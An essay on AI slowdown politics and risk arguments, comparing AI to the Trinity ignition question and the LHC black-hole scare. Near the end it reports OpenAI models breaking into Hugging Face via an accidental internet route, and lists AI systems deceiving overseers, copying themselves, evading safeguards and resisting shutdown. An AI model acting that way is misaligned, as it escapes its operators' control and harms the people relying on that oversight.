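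Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were among those who agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's chief AI official until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his argument that these companies *are* the frontier, so they could prevent superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. In exchange for slowing down, the companies wanted the government to suspend antitrust law and to replace product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, with an approval process. Sacks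 said they should stop asking for both, and described the antitrust request as "so you can form a cartel". He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Sacks has a point about the first step, since a company that believes its next model is too dangerous to build doesn't need permission not to build it. His answer works less well for an agreement between companies. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. It is unclear whether a safety agreement would count, so a company's lawyers might well advise against one. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed the July letter, weeks before Sacks called it a pretence.

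Liability is also a poor defence against the largest harms. It gives a company reason to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so a disaster costing ten times that much looks no worse to its shareholders than one that just bankrupts it. A disaster that killed everyone would also leave no one to sue the company.

In November Amodei published his outline for a law, which would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. If generations are six months apart, the wait would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen's column of 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026),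 ran under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted it and added that perhaps the companies just want to protect their position and keep out newcomers.

The suspicion is reasonable. Risk assessments and audits cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so they are a greater burden on the small one. If all the leading companies wait equally long, their ranking also tends to stay the same. But a compulsory wait most hurts the company with the strongest model, which in November was probably Anthropic, because that company gains most from using its model at once. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors could have designed a rule that hurt it less. In any case, Amodei's motives don't determine whether a wait would make anyone safer, and Congress could adopt the wait while exempting small companies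 from the paperwork.

### When a race is a reason to hurry

Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This resembles the argument for the Manhattan Project, and simple arithmetic helps show what it assumes.

Suppose that going ahead now carries a risk *r* of catastrophe, and that waiting would cut it to *w*. If we wait, a rival gets there first with probability *q*, and the rival's version carries a risk *s*. Waiting is then safer if

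q × s + (1 − q) × w < r

Suppose r is 10%, w is 5% and the rival is twice as dangerous as we are, so s is 20%. Waiting is then safer if the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of getting there first. If the rival is only as dangerous as we are, so s is also 10%, waiting is safer unless the rival is certain to get there first.

For atmospheric ignition, s and r were the same, because a German bomb would have exploded in the same air. The race with Germany was therefore a reason to hurry only because of what Hitler would have done with a working bomb, and not a reason to hurry past the ignition question. Compton told Buck that even Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind.

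The case for racing to build AI depends on believing either that the rival would be more reckless or that its victory would be a disaster even if its AI stayed under control. Amodei's essays stress the second belief. Both may be correct about China, but Chinese developers can believe the same about the United States, and if each side does, both will race.

The formula also clarifies a point Amodei makes in November about waiting. He rejects comparing AI to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people build it. The Los Alamos physicists did face a fixed risk. Nitrogen would either burn or not, and more time could only have helped them find out which. More time can let AI developers reduce the danger itself, so waiting is more valuable for them than it was for the physicists, if they use the time well.

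Amodei thinks they now could. Slowing down in 2023 made little sense to him because studying the models of the time would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from present models. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but the same reasoning always favours waiting a little longer before slowing down, since researchers will learn more from the next model, even though it will also be more dangerous.

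Much depends on q, which governments have often misjudged. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had four. American officials have also underestimated the Soviets. They expected them to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four years, with a lot of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. A country that races ahead can end up supplying its rival, and an AI company with weak security could do the same if someone stole its weights.

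China is easier to observe than Germany was in 1942, and more clearly a competitor, since its AI programme exists and the German bomb did not. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can test them, whereas Groves had to infer the state of German physics from rumours and tests of river water. A secret government project would be harder to observe, and assuming the worst about one could justify developing AI at almost any speed.

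Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, thought American companies could probably coordinate and that a race with China was the larger threat. Amodei supports talks with China and continued limits on selling it advanced chips. In September, he welcomed a White House step towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. The two countries have managed little other coordination so far.

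### "Oppenheimer moments"

When the film *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023, its director, Christopher Nolan, said leading AI researchers were calling this their "Oppenheimer moment". The same summer, Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* about how reverently many of them treated Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. People still use the phrase, along with "Trinity moment", for quite different things, including a test that might end the world, a scientist's regret, and the point at which politicians take over what scientists have made.

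Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, means the last of these. Torenberg, who works for the venture capital firm a16z, was writing about Anthropic's reluctance to give the US government the military access it wanted. He imagines President Truman in 1945 taking a call from Oppenheimer, who runs a private company that has just tested an atomic bomb. The company will sell it, but only with a switch that disarms it near cities. Torenberg doubts that Truman should accept these terms, and concludes that the choice is "no longer whether to build such weapons, but only whom to entrust".

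The story is a good way to ask who should control a dangerous technology, and Torenberg admits that the answer isn't obvious. But it starts after the test, when the bomb already existed and had not ignited the atmosphere. An AI developer deciding whether to train a stronger model is in the position Los Alamos was in before the test, when not going ahead was still an option. Giving the decision to the government wouldn't guarantee a better safety check either. The Manhattan Project was a government project, and only its own physicists reviewed the risk of ignition.

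In the comment he attached to the July letter, quoted in Deseret News, Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere "but chose to run a test detonation anyways". He feared that countries racing to build AI would take similarly excessive risks.

The story that the Trinity physicists knowingly gambled with the world is mostly wrong. They took seriously the possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but by July 1945 they believed they had ruled it out by calculation, using assumptions chosen to exaggerate the risk. Teller, who first raised the alarm, co-authored the 1946 paper that dismissed the danger. But that paper also called for more work, so the physicists did not claim the question was settled beyond doubt.

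After this correction, Trinity no longer supports the usual moral that people in a race will knowingly risk everything. We don't know whether they would have, because the calculation came out well. If it had come out badly, in 1942 or in the spring of 1945, perhaps Compton would have stopped the project, as he later said, or perhaps someone would have found reasons to doubt the calculation. AI developers are closer to that untested case, since some of them think the danger is real and are going ahead.

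The race with Germany, rather than the physics, offers a different lesson. Fear of a German bomb was enough to start the project, but the project continued after that fear had gone. Nobody had said beforehand what news about Germany would justify stopping or slowing down, so when such news came in November 1944, it led only to Joseph Rotblat's resignation. An AI company that says it must hurry because of a rival could avoid this by stating in advance what news about that rival would change its plans, and by asking someone outside the company to keep checking for it. It could also let employees who resign for reasons like Rotblat's explain to their colleagues why they are leaving.

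## Does the LHC black-hole scare show that AI fears are exaggerated?

Some sceptics think AI companies are worrying about a danger that doesn't exist. In 2008 people predicted that the LHC would destroy the Earth, and it did not. These sceptics see the fear of AI as another in a long line of failed prophecies, and conclude that an AI developer has no more reason to stop than CERN had.

### The argument from failed prophecies

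The LHC scare suits the argument that AI fears are exaggerated better than most past alarms do. It rested on a definite prediction that a black hole would form, fail to evaporate and swallow the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) calls the people who believed this "an unhappy few". They went to court to stop the machine, but CERN ran it anyway and the disaster didn't happen. Nobody can credit the warnings with preventing it, because CERN didn't change the collisions in response.

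Even so, published versions of the argument rarely name the LHC. Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*, by the physicist Tony Rothman (2013), groups the RHIC and LHC scares with the one about the Mayan calendar, but it isn't about AI. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* discusses the LHC alongside AI and calls the black-hole objection "almost laughable", but it uses the case to ask how probable the end of humanity must be before it outweighs an activity's benefits.

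People argue from past panics in general much more often than from the LHC, especially since September 2026, when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's estimate put extinction in the news. The political scientist John Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) treats fear of AI as the successor to fears of chemical warfare, nuclear war, a rising Japan and terrorism. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) lists nuclear war, the ozone hole and climate change as earlier fears, and its *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls the end of the world one of humanity's oldest catch cries. According to algon33's *the doomers were right*, LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

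Ben Landau-Taylor gives the most careful version of this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He dates popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, and finds much the same pattern in each scare. Intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if it went far enough, such as fallout covering the whole Earth. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two. Campaigners and journalists drop the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, and nobody admits to having been wrong. He thinks people making predictions about AI go from "possible" to "soon" in the same way. His essay mentions particle accelerator disasters only in a list of fears that never gripped the public.

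Landau-Taylor concedes that each prediction needs judging on its merits, but the argument is still useful. If many respected people would fear for the world whether or not it was in danger, their fear is weak evidence of danger.

### Which past alarms count

The lists mix very different cases. Television was supposed to stop people reading and coffee houses to upset the social order, but neither prediction was about extinction, so their failure says little about predictions that are. Other alarms came to nothing because people acted on them:

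| Alarm | Were specialists alarmed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, before 1939 | Divided | Physicists built them by 1945 |
| Famine from overpopulation, 1968 | Some | Food became more plentiful |
| Engineered DNA, 1970s | Yes | Biologists took precautions and later relaxed them |
| Ozone loss, 1970s and 1980s | Yes | Governments phased out the chemicals responsible |
| Computer failures in 2000 (Y2K) | Yes | Programmers corrected the software in time |
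| Black holes at the LHC, 2008 | Hardly any | No disaster, and no change to the collisions |

The ozone layer is a particularly poor example of a false alarm, since the chemicals were destroying it. Y2K is nearly as poor an example, because many programs stored the year as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Rothman calls the scare a con, or at least a serious mistake, and puts the cost to the United States at an estimated $300 billion. Some of that money was probably wasted, but much of it paid for repairs. He also mocks people who warn of trouble in 2038, but they are right. Many older systems count the seconds since the start of 1970 in a number that can't go above about 2.1 billion, a limit it will reach in January 2038.

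Sceptics could make a stronger case from engineered DNA than from the LHC. In the 1970s, biologists learning to join DNA from different organisms worried that they might create something dangerous, so they paused some experiments and agreed on safety rules. The experiments turned out to be mostly safe. Paul Berg, who led the effort, said in 2007 that they had "overestimated the risks", as AI Impacts recounts. Insiders were alarmed, as many are in AI, and they were wrong about the size of the danger. Berg still thought their caution had been sensible, because they had no data. They could also loosen the rules as the data came in.

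Six hand-picked cases cannot give a reliable failure rate, but the table suggests that when most specialists were alarmed, the problem was usually real or at least worth some precautions. The LHC scare did not alarm most specialists.

### What one false alarm is worth

Freitas-Groff used lists of feared inventions to estimate the chance that the next one causes extinction. Adding the LHC would lower the estimate from 0.617% to 0.610% for a list of eighty inventions, and from about 6.3% to 5.6% for a list of seven.

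Even this is generous, because it treats the LHC as a risk that might have gone either way. Physicists were practically certain beforehand that it was safe, and an outcome that everyone well informed expected can't teach them much. Carpineti (2026), in *Black Holes, Weird Particles, And False Vacuum Decay*, ends an account of the scare by remarking that the LHC has run for almost two decades "and we are still here". That is reassuring about the LHC, but it is no reason to change one's mind about a different technology. (For anything that kills everyone, observation selection weakens the evidence further.)

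Mueller complains that the new warnings can never be proved wrong. If humanity is still here in ten years, someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction can claim to have been "90 percent right". He is correct, and a safe decade would be only weak evidence against that estimate. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the true chance is 10% or 0.1%. A safe decade has a probability of 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. After one, the person should still think it 47% likely that the 10% figure was right, down from 50%.

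But the same arithmetic weakens his own examples. If the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1% a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, humanity would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The absence of such a war therefore does not show that the fear was unwarranted.

A long list of failures is better evidence than a single one. If twenty independent warnings each had a 10% chance of coming true, there would be only a 12% chance that all of them failed, so a record like that would be a fair reason to distrust the next warning of the same kind. The list would have to include any warnings that came true. Past failures count most heavily against people who are nearly certain. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was heading for a nuclear world war and that nothing could prevent it. A few such failures are enough to make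 confident forecasters look unreliable, which is more of a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than for Hubinger.

A sensible policy can also produce many false alarms. Shermer (2026), in *AI Apocalypse Redux*, explains our readiness to expect doom with the example of an early human ancestor who hears a rustle in the grass. If she wrongly suspects a predator, she loses almost nothing, but if she wrongly assumes it is the wind, she may be eaten. Evolution therefore favoured minds that see danger too readily. Suppose that being eaten is a thousand times as bad as moving away for no reason. She should then move whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand, and nearly all her alarms may be false. How far this applies to AI depends on how much we lose by taking precautions. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that exaggerated fear can produce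 rules that stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. We would certainly lose more from a ban on advanced AI than she does by moving away, but some precautions, such as better monitoring, are fairly cheap.

### Calm specialists and alarmed builders

In 2008 nearly all the specialists were calm about the LHC, and the alarm came from outside the field. People who couldn't follow the physics could reasonably trust the physicists, and those who trusted them were right.

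Applying the same rule to AI gives a different answer, because many of the specialists are frightened, including Hinton and Hubinger. Bengio warned in May that the race between AI companies could bring extinction closer (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). But LeCun, who pioneered modern AI alongside Hinton and Bengio, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

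An essay in UnHerd argues that the early 1930s are a closer parallel to AI than the LHC scare. The chemist Frederick Soddy had argued since 1909 that atoms might release enough energy to power cities or blow them up. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The essay concludes that a lay person in 1933, who could not have known which expert to believe, should have been uncertain and therefore somewhat scared.

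Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is as selective an example as the LHC, since plenty of eminent sceptics have been right, but it shows how an expert can go wrong. He knew that firing protons at lithium used more energy than it released, but wrongly assumed that no other process would do better. If CERN's physicists had overlooked a process, they would still have had the cosmic-ray argument, but those who call extinction from AI ridiculous have no similar argument.

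Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, bases a criticism on this difference, presenting apocalyptic fear as a habit of elites. In 1014 the Archbishop of York preached that the world was nearing its end, while ordinary people worried about raids on their villages. Robbins notes that, until recently, AI had not featured in British surveys that let people name their own concerns. Surveys that ask about AI directly find more concern. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites an American firm's poll of about 2,300 people in September 2026, in which 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics accuse the firm of asking leading questions. In any case, an elite fear can be correct, as was the alarm about the ozone layer, which began with a few chemists.

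### Whether insiders know, and what they gain

The sceptics' best answer is that AI insiders are experts on the wrong subject. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball is dismayed that hardly anyone examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks politicians and the media have let the industry set the terms of the debate, and that old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose work nobody else can understand have helped it do so. A month earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wrote that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air".

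In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) questions how much an insider's experience can show. He argues that Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, probably knows what people there believe, but that the job would not have taught him how a war between people and machines would go. Marcus says he has never seen anyone from that world explain in a sophisticated way how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every human.

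This is a serious objection, and splitting the 10% into its parts shows how much the objection could lower it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that companies build superintelligent AI within ten years, a 40% chance that they then fail to control it, and a 50% chance that an uncontrolled system kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. Insiders know useful things about the first two numbers, including test results that outsiders haven't seen. They have no special knowledge of the third, which depends on biology, war and how societies cope with disaster. A sceptic who accepts the first two numbers but cuts the third to 5% gets 1%. To get down to Compton's three in a million, the sceptic would have to put the third below one in 60,000, which would take a strong argument and not just doubts about the insiders' expertise.

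CERN's physicists didn't have this gap in their expertise. Every step from the collision to the swallowed planet was a question of physics.

The other complaint is that the warnings are good for business. O'Connell argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that apocalyptic ideas help the industry attract investment. Pitcher suspects in *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry announces that it will kill us all. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

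However, Marcus and Ball both accept that the warners are sincere, and the dates support this. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest alarm came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares, but that the worry is much older and helped to motivate many of their founders. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Fear can also cost a company money if voters demand strict laws. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. CERN's physicists, for example, had a motive to reassure people, and their argument was still right.

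Ball also worries, following the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, that talk of extinction may obscure fraud, deepfakes and other harms that AI already does. It can also shift the blame from companies to machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had accidentally left its models a route to the internet before the models broke into Hugging Face. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the AI off at any time, "had they been paying attention". This is fair criticism of OpenAI, but it isn't very reassuring, because inattentive operators could contribute to a real catastrophe.

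### The LHC as a gamble with everyone's lives

Some people use the same episode to argue the opposite, that a handful of physicists risked the whole world on an experiment without asking anyone and AI executives are now doing the same. The Environmental Law Institute has published a mild form of this complaint. It reports that shortly before the LHC started, the physicist Sean Carroll put the chance of a planet-eating black hole at less than one in a trillion trillion, but that the public had no formal opportunity to comment on the risk, of the kind Americans usually get before a federal agency makes a new rule.

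The complaint about consent is reasonable, but "gamble" misstates what the physicists knew. They had strong theoretical grounds for thinking the disaster impossible, and evidence from old stars in case the theory was wrong. Philosophy Now emphasizes that most physicists called the catastrophe extremely unlikely and none called it utterly impossible. Physics World asked John Ellis, who led the 2008 review, whether physicists should just tell the media there was no chance. "I'm a scientist," he said. "We deal in probabilities." He was declining to claim absolute certainty, which no experiment or theory can give, rather than reporting a real danger.

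Hubinger's "over 10%" is a different kind of statement. If he is anywhere near right, AI companies are gambling in a way that CERN was not, so critics of those companies weaken their own case by comparing them to CERN.

### An answer about the mechanism

Physicists ridiculed the black-hole scare. Rothman called the people behind it "latter-day Nostradamuses". But some physicists also worked to answer it. Ellis said that colleagues had taken "months" out of their research to calculate how the tiny black holes would behave, although there would almost certainly never be any.

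The published safety argument for the LHC addressed each step of the feared disaster. CERN explained why black holes shouldn't form or last, and the 2008 review also covered the case in which they formed and lasted.

This approach made the critics' and the physicists' credentials much less important. In 2008 the Russian physicist Grigory Vilkovisky claimed that black holes radiate away only about half their mass. Rothman recalled in Project Syndicate that people online argued about his and Vilkovisky's qualifications instead of asking whether the claim was true. Whether it was true hardly mattered for the LHC's safety, because Giddings and Mangano had already worked out what black holes would do if they never evaporated.

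Much of the argument about AI has also focused on credentials, such as Coxon's youth and Hinton's Nobel Prize. Some sceptics do discuss the mechanism. Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. Neither point is convincing as it stands. People are intelligent enough to value other species and have still driven many to extinction, and the other AI systems would help only if people still controlled them. Still, others can examine and improve these arguments, which makes them more useful than a list of past panics.

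The people who raise the alarm also need to describe a mechanism. Opponents of the LHC said exactly what they feared, so physicists could check it. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. Some of the early steps toward catastrophe are clear enough, and Axios lists several: a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist shutdown. Researchers can test for these behaviors and have already seen models do some of them on a small scale. The later steps, from a system that nobody can shut down to the death of everyone, are much less clear, and Marcus finds even Yudkowsky and Soares's account of them weak. A company that thinks the fear is exaggerated could follow CERN's example by publishing why it expects the sequence to fail at a particular step, and what would prevent a disaster if it didn't.
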